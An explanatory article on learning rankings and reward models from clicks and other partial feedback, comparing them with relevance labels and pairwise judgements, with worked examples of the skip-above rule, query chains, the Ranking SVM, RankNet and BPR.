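# Learning preferences from clicks and other partial feedback, compared with pairwise human judgements

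## Relevance labels, clicks and pairwise comparisons

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates what people prefer, so that a system can rank or write things for them. Search engines, recommender systems and chatbots all rely on it. Their builders learn partly from *explicit judgements*, the preferences or grades that people give on request. They also learn from *implicit feedback*, which is behaviour in ordinary use, such as a click, a copy or an edit, that they read as a sign of preference. Implicit feedback is much cheaper to collect than explicit judgements, but it is nearly always *partial feedback*, which reveals only part of a person's ordering of the items. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how far implicit feedback can replace explicit judgements, first for search engines and lately for language models.

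### One page of results

Suppose a person types "when was the salvation army founded" into a search engine. (The query comes from a 2019 test collection of TREC, the series of search evaluations that the US standards institute NIST runs.) The engine returns ten results, and the person clicks only the fourth. Ten results form 45 pairs and can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The kind of feedback affects how much of this person's preferred order a researcher can recover.

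| Feedback | What the person does | What goes on record | Pairs put in order, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten relevance labels | Grades each result from 0 to 3 | Ten grades, some of them equal | At most 37 |
| A full ordering | Ranks all ten from best to worst | One complete order | 45 |
| One pairwise judgement | Reads two results and names the better | One preference | 1 |
| One click | Clicks the fourth result | The query, the list and the click | 3, given an assumption |

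A *relevance label* is a person's explicit grade of how well one item answers one query. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scale that NIST's assessors used for this query. They gave a 3 to a passage that is devoted to the question and contains the exact answer, a 2 to one with some answer, which may be unclear or buried in other material, a 1 to a related passage that does not answer the question, and a 0 to an irrelevant one. A passage on how William Booth founded the organisation in London's East End in 1865 got a 3. A passage that says only that the name came into use in 1878 got a 0, although a lenient reader might have given it a 1.

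Grading ten results with only four grades must produce ties, so the labels order at most 37 of the 45 pairs. But labels also record whether any of the results is good, which an ordering cannot show because a person can rank ten useless pages from best to worst.

A pairwise judgement is "full" in the sense that a person has read both items and said which they prefer, even if nobody judges all 45 pairs. One such judgement rules out half of the possible orders.

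The click goes into a *click log*, a record of queries, the ranked lists that users saw and the items they clicked. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, writes each entry as a triplet (q, r, c): the query, the ranking and the set of clicked links. The triplet doesn't include preferences, so the researcher has to infer them from an assumption. Joachims uses the skip-above rule, which assumes that a person prefers a clicked item to every unclicked item above it. Here it yields three pairs, with result four ahead of results one, two and three. Only a quarter of the possible orders fit all three pairs, so if the rule holds, the click rules out more orders than the pairwise judgement does. But nobody asked this person about results one to three, so the pairs are only as reliable as the rule.

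### Preference functions and scoring functions

A system that learns from such records must learn a rule for ordering new items. *Learning to Order Things*, by Cohen, Schapire and Singer, first published in short form in 1998, bases this rule on a *preference function*, which takes two items, u and v, and returns a number PREF(u, v) between 0 and 1. A value near 1 is a strong recommendation to rank u above v, a value near 0 is a strong recommendation to rank u below v, and a value near 1/2 is effectively no recommendation.

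A *scoring function* f takes one item at a time and gives it a number, so that sorting by the number gives a ranking. (Cohen and colleagues call it an ordering function.) Every scoring function has a preference function inside it:

- R_f(u, v) = 1 if f(u) > f(v)
- R_f(u, v) = 0 if f(u) < f(v)
- R_f(u, v) = 1/2 if the two scores are equal or either item has no score

The reverse does not hold, because a preference function can rank a above b, b above c, and c above a. Scores cannot produce such a cycle, because if f(a) > f(b) and f(b) > f(c), then f(a) > f(c). Two items can tie, but a tie only leaves their order open. Ten search results need only ten scores, whereas a preference function has a separate value for each of the 45 pairs, and those values need not be consistent with one another.

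Combined preferences can form a cycle even when every contributor is consistent. Cohen and colleagues give a construction that can be illustrated with three search engines, each of which has indexed only two of three pages. The first engine ranks a above b, the second b above c, and the third c above a. Each abstains on any pair that includes the page it lacks, which counts as 1/2. If the three engines have equal weight, PREF(a, b) = (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3, and PREF(b, c) and PREF(c, a) are also 2/3. The combined preferences are therefore a over b, b over c and c over a, so any ordering of the three pages contradicts at least one of them.

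The second task is to find the list that contradicts the preference function least. Cohen and colleagues prove this problem NP-complete, even for weighted averages of simple orderings like those of the three engines, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their approximate method scores each item by adding up the preferences in its favour and subtracting those against it, puts the item with the highest total first, removes it, and repeats with the remaining items. The resulting list always has at least half as much agreement with the preference function as the best possible list. In their tests on small random problems, a refined version came within about 5% of the best.

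With a scoring function, the second job is sorting the items by score. However, no set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so if the feedback contains one, the scores will misrepresent part of it. This seems acceptable for most ranking, since the user needs a list in the end and a list cannot contain a cycle either.

### Why settle for less than a label

Reliable labels need careful people, who are expensive and slow. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) compares groups of labellers for Microsoft's search engine Bing. Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate than the typical crowd worker, but they cost eight times as much and got through a hundredth of the work. The best crowd workers were 19% more accurate than the typical one and cost five times as much.

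Clicks can be collected in far larger numbers than expert judgements. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) describes a dataset that the Chinese search company Baidu released from its April 2022 traffic. It contains more than 1.2 billion search sessions with clicks, but only 7,008 queries with expert annotations. Clicks are also easy to record. In Joachims's set-up, every link on the results page led to an intermediate server, which recorded the query's number and the link's address before redirecting the user to the page. He describes the information in these logs as virtually free and much more timely than data from user studies.

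Few users give feedback when asked for it directly. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google over nine weeks. Each reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the developers rated only about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns (0.6%). In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of 1–3% of users for such buttons, along with earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make people less satisfied.

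The cost argument for using clicks instead of relevance labels has weakened since 2002, because language models can now produce the labels. At Bing, GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than the typical crowd worker at a twentieth of the cost. Agichtein and colleagues have a model write a small grading program for each query. Each program costs $0.17 to $0.49 to produce and then grades any number of documents at no further cost.

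A cheap label doesn't capture the searcher's own view, because the assessor, whether a person or a model, has to guess what somebody else wanted. Bing chose its model by testing it against about 2.5 million preference pairs from people who rated results for their own searches, and on that test the model beat even the company's staff. Clicks, despite their faults, also come from the searcher.

### Why a click is not a grade

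A click is evidence of a relative preference, so it is a mistake to label every clicked page relevant and every unclicked page irrelevant. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an email user who looks at a list of unread messages and opens the third one first. We can reasonably infer only that the third message should have been ranked ahead of the others. The choice doesn't show whether the message is urgent, and we can't calculate a numerical degree of urgency from it. Ratings have a milder form of the same problem, since a "7" from one person need not mean the same as a "7" from another.

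The best-known evidence comes from LASER, an experimental search engine covering about 30,000 pages on the web server of Carnegie Mellon University's computer science department. *A Machine Learning Architecture for Optimizing Web Search Engines* (Boyan, Freitag and Joachims, 1996) describes a four-week experiment in early 1996 in which LASER chose at random among three ranking methods for each query. The crudest method counted how many of the query's words appeared on a page. TFIDF, a standard formula, gave more weight to words that were frequent on the page but rare in the collection. The hand-tuned method also used the page's structure, such as by giving extra weight to words in titles and headlines. People who judged the results found the three methods substantially different in quality, as Joachims later reported, but clicks barely differed between one method's lists and another's.

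| Ranking method | Average rank of clicks on its own lists | Average rank it gives to pages that users clicked on any method's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 6.26 ± 1.14 | 36.27 ± 4.14 |
| TFIDF | 6.18 ± 1.33 | 25.91 ± 3.64 |
| Hand-tuned | 6.04 ± 0.92 | 16.22 ± 2.72 |

(The margins are two standard errors.)

Clicks had an average rank of about six for all three methods, whereas the best method's clicks should have been nearest the top if a click marked a page as relevant in the way a label does. Joachims attributes this to users scanning only the first ten or so links and clicking whichever look most promising, however good or bad they are in absolute terms. Users may never see a far better page lower down. This is *position bias*, the effect of an item's place in the list on whether people see and click it, apart from its relevance.

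There are too few data to conclude that click rank is unrelated to quality. LASER answered about 1,400 queries in those weeks across all three methods, and users clicked on a result for only about half of them. By May, with more data, the average click ranks had begun to differ, at 6.33 for word counting and 5.33 for the hand-tuned method.

For the right-hand column, Boyan and colleagues took the same clicked pages and looked up where each of the other methods would have ranked them. Pages clicked on the word-count lists would have stood at about rank 29 in the hand-tuned ranking, while pages clicked on the hand-tuned lists would have stood at about rank 49 under word counting. The averages give equal weight to the lists of all three methods, so that none gained from having produced more of them. They fall in the expected order, and the differences between them are well beyond the margins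 of error. The clicks therefore contained information about quality, but the researchers could see it only by comparing the rankings with one another.

### The same problem in reward models

A *reward model* is a function that scores an AI system's outputs. Developers learn it from human feedback and then use it to train the system. The user's prompt corresponds to the search query, and possible responses correspond to the search results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models at Meta from both sorts of evidence. One learned from pairs of responses that annotators had compared, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one item to another depends on the difference between their scores. Another learned from whether users of the Meta AI chatbot had put a heart on a response, which they did for about 0.1%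 of messages. Like a click, a heart leaves most of the person's ordering unknown, and its absence is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with a response but has no reason to copy it. Responses also differ in their *propensity* to draw a reaction, here the probability that a satisfied user acts. This causes *selection bias*, in which some responses are more likely than others to produce recorded feedback, distorting what a model learns. Chat also lacks the search engine's main source of data because, as Chang and colleagues point out, people seldom click the links in a chatbot's answer, and when they do, it is unclear what the click means.

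## Turning a click into pairwise preferences

The skip-above rule turns each entry in a click log into a list of pairs. The pair (i, j) means that the user prefers link i to link j for this query. In Joachims's algorithm, C is the set of ranks the user clicked, and the list includes (i, j) whenever i is in C, j is not, and 1 ≤ j < i.

His example is a search for "support vector machine", a method in machine learning, after which the user clicked links 1, 3 and 7 out of ten:

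- Link 1 has nothing above it, so it gives no pairs.
- Link 3 has links 1 and 2 above it. The user clicked link 1 as well, so the only pair is 3 over 2.
- Link 7 has four unclicked links above it, which gives 7 over 2, 7 over 4, 7 over 5 and 7 over 6.

The three clicks therefore order 5 of the 45 pairs. A single click at rank i gives i − 1 pairs, so a click on the tenth link gives nine and a click on the first gives none. With several clicks, the k-th clicked link from the top, at rank r, gives r − k pairs because the clicked links above it don't count, so the three clicks in the example give 0, 1 and 4 pairs.

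The rule makes no pairs from links 8, 9 and 10, which are below the lowest click, because the log would be the same whether the user read and rejected them or never scrolled that far. It also doesn't rank the three clicked links against each other. In every pair it does make, the preferred link is the one that appeared lower in the results.

The list leaves out 3 over 4 because the user may not yet have seen link 4 when they clicked link 3. They presumably saw it later, on the way down to link 7, but by then they had already opened page 3 and may have skipped link 4 only because they expected nothing new from it. When they clicked link 7, however, link 4 was still available, and they chose link 7 instead.

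### What each pair assumes

Take the pair 7 over 4. It is sound only if four things were true of this user:

1. **They read downwards.** Otherwise they might have reached link 7 without passing link 4.
2. **They saw link 4 and considered it.** A user can scroll past a link without taking it in.
3. **They could judge from the snippet.** The user chose between two titles, extracts and addresses, and had not yet read either page. A good page with an uninformative snippet will lose to a worse page with a better one.
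4. **They clicked out of preference.** A slip of the finger produces the same log entry. So does a user who skips link 4 because they read that page yesterday.

Joachims states the assumptions about reading order and snippets, and claims only that link 3 is more relevant than link 2 with a probability higher than chance. Cohen and colleagues had earlier used the same rule for one click, but only in simulation. Their queries sought the home pages of universities and machine-learning researchers, each query had one right answer, and the simulated user always picked it. The simulation therefore guaranteed the assumptions, and Cohen and colleagues warned that some real clicks would violate them.

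*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect people to read downwards. It models a user who loses a fixed amount of utility for each item they inspect and knows that the engine has sorted the items by a noisy estimate of relevance. Such a user can never do better by inspecting items out of order. They stop once their best find is far enough above what they expect of the page, then take it or something better from outside the list. If they take an item from the list, it is better than everything above it, as the skip-above rule requires. The model doesn't support the snippet assumption, because inspecting an item reveals its true relevance at once, and Ma leaves snippets to later work.

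Ma's model also suggests inferring nothing from a lone click on the top link, because three different kinds of user click this way. One finds the first item so good that looking further would be a waste of effort. Another finds it so bad that they give up on the page. The third trusts the search engine enough to stop at the first item whatever it is.

### Variants of the rule

*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) compares the skip-above rule with four variants, two of which depend on the order of the clicks. To see how they differ on the "support vector machine" list, suppose the user clicked link 3, then link 1, then link 7.

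| Rule | Pairs from this list | Average pairs per query in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked link over every skipped link above it | 3 over 2; 7 over 2, 4, 5 and 6 | 1.37 |
| Last click only, over every skipped link above it | 7 over 2, 4, 5 and 6 | 1.18 |
| Later click over earlier click | 1 over 3; 7 over 3; 7 over 1 | 0.20 |
| Clicked link over a skipped link just above it | 3 over 2; 7 over 6 | 0.37 |
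| Clicked link over an unclicked link just below it | 1 over 2; 3 over 4; 7 over 8 | 0.68 |

(The averages are low because the participants, Cornell undergraduates searching with Google, clicked less than once per query.)

The last-click rule assumes that people learn as they search. A user who opens link 3 and then returns to the list probably didn't find what they wanted, so that click was less informed than the later click on link 7. Dropping the earlier clicks removes only one pair here, and Joachims and colleagues found the remaining pairs slightly more accurate.

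Preferring later clicks to earlier ones takes the same idea further, by treating every return to the list as a sign that the page just opened was not good enough. This suits a user who wants one answer and stops when they find it, but not one who is collecting several useful pages and may open the best one first. The study's data did not support the rule.

The other two variants compare a clicked link only with its neighbours. People are more likely to have looked at the link just above their click than at links further up, so using only that link makes it safer to assume that the user saw what they skipped. This discards three of the five pairs in the example, and accuracy did not consistently improve.

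Comparing a clicked link with the one just below it relies on users looking one link ahead, which they did about half the time. It is the only rule in the table that covers links below the last click. But its pairs are less useful for training because they all confirm the engine's existing order. Someone who always clicked the top link without reading anything would generate a preference for the first link over the second on every query.

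### Pairs across a chain of queries

All five rules compare results from a single list, so they can't help when the list contains nothing good. Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, give the example of someone who typed "NDLF" into the Cornell University library's search page, looking for the website of the National Digital Library Foundation. The engine returned only the minutes of meetings that mentioned people who worked there, so no reordering would have satisfied the user.

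People in this position usually try another query. Radlinski and Joachims call a run of reformulated queries with the same aim a *query chain*, and they use a click late in the chain as evidence about the queries before it. Suppose that a user searches for "oed", clicks nothing, searches again for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks the second result. Call the results of the first search A1, A2, A3 and so on, and those of the second search B1, B2, B3 and so on. The click on B2 now gives four pairs:

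- For the query "oxford english dictionary", B2 over B1. This is the ordinary skip-above pair.
- For the query "oed", B2 over B1 again, because the user wanted the same thing both times.
- For the query "oed", B2 over A1 and B2 over A2. The user clicked nothing on the first list, but eye-tracking suggests that people usually look at the top two results.

If the user had clicked something on the "oed" list, B2 would instead be preferred to each unclicked result there, down to the one just below the lowest click. Radlinski and Joachims also add a pair when a user clicks the top result of a list but not the second, and they apply this rule to both the current query and the earlier one.

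The pairs for "oed" matter most because B2 may not contain the string "oed" at all. An engine that matches words would then never have shown B2 for that query, so no click on the "oed" list could have promoted it. After training on such pairs, the Cornell search engine associated "oed" with the library's page on dictionaries and encyclopedias, which links to the *Oxford English Dictionary*. The top result had previously been a bulletin with screenshots of how to get there. The engine also learned to correct the common mistake of typing "lexus", which had returned no results. People who typed it often went on to search for the Lexis-Nexis database, and the database's page became the top result for "lexus".

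Chains add a good deal of data. In the second phase of the study by Joachims and colleagues, about 40% of queries drew no click, and a rule that uses only one list produces no pairs from those queries. The Cornell library's log recorded 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks between June and December 2004. Radlinski and Joachims extracted 120,134 pairs from it, only 45,610 of them from rules that ignore chains.

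The extra pairs also assume that the user still wanted the same thing. To see how often that holds, Radlinski and Joachims sorted five weeks of the library's queries into chains by hand. Of 3,418 pairs of queries that came from the same internet address within half an hour of each other, 3,096 belonged to the same chain. A trained classifier that compared the wording, results and timing did somewhat better, but they judged the gain too small to justify the computation and kept the half-hour rule. This was a small library site, and it may be harder to tell one search task from the next in general web search.

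Comparisons across queries also depend on the user's memory. When the user clicks B2, the "oed" results are no longer on the screen, so the user can only compare B2 with what they remember of A1 and A2, and may not be comparing them at all. Joachims and colleagues suspect that this is why some cross-query pairs were less reliable than pairs from a single page. The pairs from abandoned lists, like those in the "oed" example, were still reliable. Rewriting a query without clicking anything seems to be a fairly clear rejection of the top results.

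### When the first click counts most

Wei and Liu (2026), in *IncVNM*, read the order of clicks in the opposite way. Their system recommends products with uncertain outcomes, such as shares, and learns how much a user values each possible outcome. It draws its pairs from two assumptions:

- The user prefers each product they clicked to the one they clicked next.
- The user prefers the last product they clicked to every product they did not click, wherever it stood in the list.

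Wei and Liu's rule always gives n − 1 pairs for a list of n products with at least one click. For the ten links above, with clicks on 3, 1 and 7 in that order, it gives 3 over 1, 1 over 7, and 7 over each of links 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. These nine pairs imply others, such as 3 over 10, for a total of 24 of the 45 possible pairs. The skip-above rule gives five. Wei and Liu's rule contradicts the later-over-earlier rule on every pair of clicked links.

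The rule follows from how Wei and Liu assume people browse. A user looks over the products on the screen, clicks the most interesting one, comes back, clicks the best of those remaining, and continues until nothing left is worth a click. To allow for mistakes, a second version of the method can violate a pairwise preference, but with a penalty that is larger when the system's current estimate puts the two products far apart.

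However, they tested the method only on a simulated investor. They showed it eight shares at a time, and it clicked those whose value to it exceeded the median for the whole catalogue, with random errors added in some runs. It therefore evaluated all eight shares every time. The experiment can show that the system learns well from such clicks, but not that real people click this way.

### How people read lists

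In *Depth- and Breadth-First Processing of Search Result Lists*, Klöckner, Wirschum and Jameson (2004) tracked people's eyes as they worked through 25 Google results on one long page. In the first experiment, 41 people had ten minutes to gather information on a topic. In the second, 27 people could open at most ten documents and earned a reward for each relevant one, which gave them a reason to look over the list before choosing.

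| How people read the list | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on each result before moving to the next | 65% | 52% |
| Sometimes looked a few results ahead | 20% | 37% |
| Read the whole list before opening anything | 15% | 11% |

Wei and Liu's rule works only if users read the whole list first and then open results in order of preference. If a user instead decides on each result in turn, the clicks follow the order of the page. If such a user clicked links 1, 3 and 7, the rule would record 1 over 3 and 3 over 7, which only repeats the engine's ranking, and 7 over 8, 9 and 10, which the user may never have seen. Reading everything first is presumably more common with eight products on one screen than with 25 results on a scrolling page, but Wei and Liu do not test this.

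The skip-above rule works for both kinds of reader. Someone who decides on each result in turn and someone who reads the whole list first have both considered and rejected the skipped links above a click. The second reader has also rejected links further down, which the rule ignores, but this only loses information. The rule is therefore the safer choice when a developer doesn't know how people read, which is usually the case with a click log.

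Developers still use this method, even for very short lists. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Edit Next*, trained a reward model on clicks in Alibaba's Qwen App, which offers users three suggestions for editing an image they have just made. They pair a clicked suggestion only with unclicked ones above it, because the user may not have viewed those below. Each click therefore gives at most two pairs, and a click on the top suggestion gives none, but the app's traffic still produced 173,071 pairs. *EAGER* (2026) describes a shopping search system that selects its data in the same way. If a shopper clicks the second suggested query, the developers use it as a positive example and the first as a negative one, and discard the rest. But the model then learns to predict whether a shopper would click each query separately, so it isn't trained directly on the comparison between the two.

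## Training a ranking function on incomplete preferences

A pair such as "7 over 4" concerns one list that one person saw, but a search engine also has to order pages nobody has compared, for queries nobody has typed. To do this, Joachims learns a scoring function with a method he calls the Ranking SVM. He first works out how to train it on a user's complete ranking, then adapts it to the few pairs a click log provides.

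### Counting the pairs in the wrong order

Kendall's tau is a standard statistic for how well two rankings agree. A pair of items is concordant if both rankings put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With P concordant pairs and Q discordant pairs,

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

so τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Joachims gives an example with five documents. One ranking is d1, d2, d3, d4, d5 and the other is d3, d2, d1, d4, d5. They disagree about three pairs (d1 and d2, d1 and d3, d2 and d3) and agree about the other seven, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

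If one of these is the user's ideal order and the other is the engine's, the only way to raise τ is to reduce Q, because the total is always ten. Q is also related to more familiar measures of search quality. If every document is either relevant or irrelevant, the ranking with the lowest Q also gives the relevant documents the best average rank. But all mistakes count equally in Q, so swapping the top two results adds as much to it as swapping the bottom two, which far fewer people see. *Revisiting BPR* (Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general weakness of training on pairs.

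### From counting mistakes to measuring them

The Ranking SVM describes each document d, for a query q, by a list of numerical features Φ(q, d), such as how many of the query's words appear in the title. The document's score is w · Φ(q, d), where w contains one weight for each feature. Learning consists of choosing the weights. If the user prefers document i to document j, the weights should satisfy

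w · Φ(q, i) > w · Φ(q, j)

and the best weights are those that satisfy as many of these inequalities as possible.

The inequality is the same as w · (Φ(q, i) − Φ(q, j)) > 0, so each preference becomes a single *difference vector*, and the task is to find weights w that define a plane through the origin with as many difference vectors as possible on its positive side. This problem is NP-complete, as Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn (1994) point out in *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons*. If some set of weights satisfies every preference, linear programming finds one quickly. The problem is hard when preferences conflict, as clicks do, and the learner must choose which to give up. The paper also shows that, for separating planes in general, no efficient method can guarantee an error count within any constant multiple of the minimum unless P = NP. A scoring function avoids the hard problem that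 Cohen and colleagues met when they turned preferences into a list, but training one is also hard.

Joachims gets round it by measuring how badly each pair fails instead of counting failures. He requires the preferred document to lead by at least 1, and gives each pair a *slack variable* ξ, which makes up any shortfall:

w · Φ(q, i) ≥ w · Φ(q, j) + 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0

If the preferred document leads by 1.5, the slack is 0. If it leads by 0.4, the slack is 0.6, and if it trails by 2, the slack is 3. A pair in the wrong order always needs a slack of more than 1, so the total slack can never be smaller than the number of discordant pairs. The Ranking SVM then minimises

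½ w · w + C × (the sum of all the slacks)

This function is convex, so it has no false minimum in which a search could get stuck.

A lead of 1 is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights, since doubling all the weights doubles every lead without changing the order of any documents. The first term therefore penalizes large weights, which makes the learner look for a direction in which the preferred documents are well ahead even when the weights are small. The smallest lead measured along that direction is the *margin*, which equals 1 divided by the length of w if no pair needs slack. The constant C sets how much margin the learner gives up for fewer errors.

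A support vector machine (SVM) normally separates two classes of points with the widest possible gap. Here the points are difference vectors, but the mathematics is otherwise the same, so Joachims could train the Ranking SVM by adapting his existing SVM software.

### Leaving out the missing pairs

For click data, Joachims keeps only the constraints for the skip-above pairs and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. The method doesn't treat missing pairs as ties or unclicked pages as irrelevant.

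A small example shows how the method orders pairs that nobody compared. Suppose that an engine shows three items with two features each, and the user clicks the third. The skip-above rule gives 3 over 1 and 3 over 2, with difference vectors (−0.8, 1) and (−0.3, 0.8). Without slack, the constraints on the two weights are:

- −0.8w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1
- −0.3w₁ + 0.8w₂ ≥ 1

The smallest weight vector that meets the second constraint is (−0.3, 0.8) divided by its squared length, 0.73, which gives about (−0.41, 1.10). These weights also meet the first constraint, with a lead of 1.42, so they are the solution.

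| Item | Features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −0.41 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.01 |
| 3 (clicked) | (0.2, 1) | 1.01 |

The function ranks item 2 above item 1, although the user never chose between them, because item 2 is more like the clicked item, with less of the first feature and more of the second. But the weights (1, 1.8) also satisfy both constraints, and they rank item 1 above item 2. The Ranking SVM excludes these weights only because their vector is longer, with a length of 2.06 compared with 1.17. The order of items 1 and 2 is therefore a guess, and its quality depends on whether the features capture what the user cares about. The function can use the same weights to score a page that no user has ever seen.

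### The logistic alternative

The slack is one way to penalise a wrong order, and a smoother penalty has become at least as common. In 2005, Burges, Shaked and colleagues, in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced RankNet, a neural network that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. In its simplest form, the probability that item i should rank above item j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

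and the loss, if i is in fact the preferred item, is −ln P = ln(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, and developers train reward models with the same loss.

| Lead of the preferred item | Slack | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 |

Once the lead reaches 1, the slack is zero, and increasing the lead further doesn't reduce the loss. The logistic loss never reaches zero. In the three-item example, doubling the weights would always reduce it, so this method also needs a penalty on large weights.

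The logistic version can also represent disagreement between judges. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* points out that the target can be a measured probability, which researchers might estimate by showing the same pair to several judges. If seven out of ten judges prefer the first item, the loss is lowest when that item's score is higher by ln(7/3), about 0.85, and a larger lead increases the loss.

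### The Striver experiments

Joachims tested the Ranking SVM on Striver, a search engine he built on top of five others: Google, MSNSearch, Excite, Altavista and Hotbot. Striver sent each query to all five, pooled the top 100 links from each, and displayed the 50 that its own ranking function placed highest. Users saw only the title and address of each page. Of roughly 20,000 features, 38 recorded how the five engines had ranked the link and three measured how well its title and address matched the query. Most of the rest identified particular addresses, domains and countries.

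For the offline experiment, he used Striver for all his own searches in October 2001, with Google's and MSNSearch's results merged into one list. This gave 112 queries with at least one click. He trained the function on some of these queries and tested it on the others, averaging over 10 to 20 random splits. As the number of training queries rose to 80, the share of test preferences that the function violated fell to about 10%. Google's and MSNSearch's rankings violated substantially more.

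The comparison put Google and MSNSearch at a greater disadvantage than it seems, because skip-above pairs always contradict the displayed list, which here was made up of their results. The experiment also had only one user, who had designed the features. Joachims considered it a proof of concept, and it did not show whether the learned ranking was better for people who search.

The online experiment began on 31 October 2001 with about 20 users. By 20 November they had produced 260 queries with clicks, which were used to train a new function. From then until 2 December, Striver merged the learned ranking with one of three others, chosen at random, so that users saw nearly the same number of links from each (a technique called interleaving). One of the three was Toprank, a simple rule that listed every engine's first result, then every engine's second, and so on.

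| Learned ranking against | More clicks on learned | Fewer clicks on learned | Equal clicks | No clicks | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 | 88 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 40 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 52 |

All three differences are statistically significant at the 95% level. The result against Toprank suggests that the gain did not come merely from pooling five engines. Still, on more than half of the queries in the Google comparison, the clicks favoured neither side.

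### Fifty extra constraints for each click

The training data in both experiments included preferences that no user had expressed. For each clicked page, Joachims added 50 constraints, each requiring that page to score higher than a page drawn at random from the pooled links. He expected an ideal ranking to satisfy most of these constraints, and added them to stabilise the result and keep it fairly close to the original rankings.

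Radlinski and Joachims later explained that skip-above pairs are not enough on their own, because an engine could satisfy them all by reversing its list. The learned order in the three-item example, 3, 2, 1, is such a reversal. In Striver, negative weights on the features for a high rank in Google and the other engines would have had a similar effect. The random pairs discourage this. A clicked page usually comes from near the top of several hundred candidates, and a random page usually doesn't, so a reversed ranking would violate most of the 50 random pairs.

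The random pairs also outnumber the pairs from real feedback. A click on the fourth link gives three skip-above pairs and 50 random ones. Joachims reports no version trained on only one kind, so the experiments can't show how much of the improvement came from the skip-above rule and how much from learning what clicked pages have in common. It is also unclear whether the random pairs, which are presumably easier to order correctly, count towards the 10% error rate.

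For the Cornell library's search engine, Radlinski and Joachims used a different safeguard against a wholesale reversal of the ranking, one that adds no artificial preferences. They gave each page 28 features for its original rank: whether it was in the top 1, the top 2 and so on up to the top 10, then the same for every fifth rank from 15 to 100. They required the weight on each of these features to be at least 1, so the original first result starts with at least 28 points and the hundredth with at least 1. Other features connect particular query words to particular pages, and these can lift a new page to the top only if enough clicks support it.

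### What twenty colleagues can show

Striver's online users were researchers and students in one AI group at the University of Dortmund, and the learned weights reflect this. The two largest weights, 0.60 for a match between the query and the page's title and 0.48 for a place in Google's top ten, would make sense for almost anyone. But the function also gave 0.22 to pages on CiteSeer, a site for scientific papers, 0.17 to German addresses, and −0.15 to Finnish ones. Such weights could easily make results worse for the general public.

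The same people supplied the clicks for training and testing, so the experiment shows that the function adapted to them but not that it would beat Google for anyone else. Joachims limits his conclusion to "this group of users". He regards the close fit as an advantage, because a general search engine has to suit everyone, whereas a function that learns from clicks can suit a small group at little cost. He leaves open how large the group should be. A larger group provides more clicks, but its members have less in common. He also doesn't know how much one user could distort the ranking by repeatedly clicking the same links, a risk that is much smaller among colleagues than on a public site.

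The Cornell library experiment had a wider range of users and more data. From December 2004 to February 2005, Radlinski and Joachims compared their learned ranking with the library's original one on 1,210 queries, again by merging the two lists. Users clicked more on the learned ranking for 392 queries, more on the original for 239, and equally on both for 579. This is better evidence that the method works outside a single research group, although a university library is still a specialised site.

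### Pairing a choice with everything else

Striver supplemented the skip-above rule with random pairs. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2009) builds its whole method from similar pairs. Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) is for recommender systems, such as one for an online shop that has a record of what each customer has bought but not what they considered and rejected. A customer may dislike an item they haven't bought, or they may gladly buy it next week.

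A common approach at the time was to label purchases 1 and everything else 0. But the items labelled 0 are exactly those that the shop will later need to rank. A model flexible enough to fit these labels perfectly would predict 0 for all of them and could not rank them at all. BPR instead assumes that a user prefers each item they chose to each item they did not. It infers nothing about two chosen items or two unchosen ones. For a user u, a chosen item i and an unchosen item j, it maximises the sum of

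ln σ(x_ui − x_uj)

minus a penalty on large parameters, where x_ui is the user's predicted score for item i and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). This is the logistic loss with its sign reversed. The "Bayesian" part is the penalty, which follows from assuming in advance that the parameters are probably close to zero.

In the most common version of BPR, the system learns a list of numbers for each user and each item, and the score is the dot product of the user's list and the item's list. If two customers have bought many of the same things, their lists become similar, so a purchase by one raises that item's score for the other. BPR thus infers missing preferences from other people's choices, whereas the Ranking SVM infers them from features that a developer has designed.

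Rendle and colleagues tested BPR on 426,612 purchases by 10,000 customers of the online shop Rossmann, and on 565,738 film ratings by 10,000 Netflix users. They hid one choice per user and measured how often each model ranked it above the items the user had not chosen. BPR did best on both datasets. On Netflix, a BPR model with eight numbers per user and item did about as well as a model with 128 that was trained on weighted 0–1 labels instead.

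The Netflix test also shows how weak the assumption can be. The researchers removed the star ratings and kept only a record of which films each user had rated, so a film the user gave one star counted as preferred to every film the user had not rated. The test measured how well BPR predicts what people will choose to rate, rather than what they will like.

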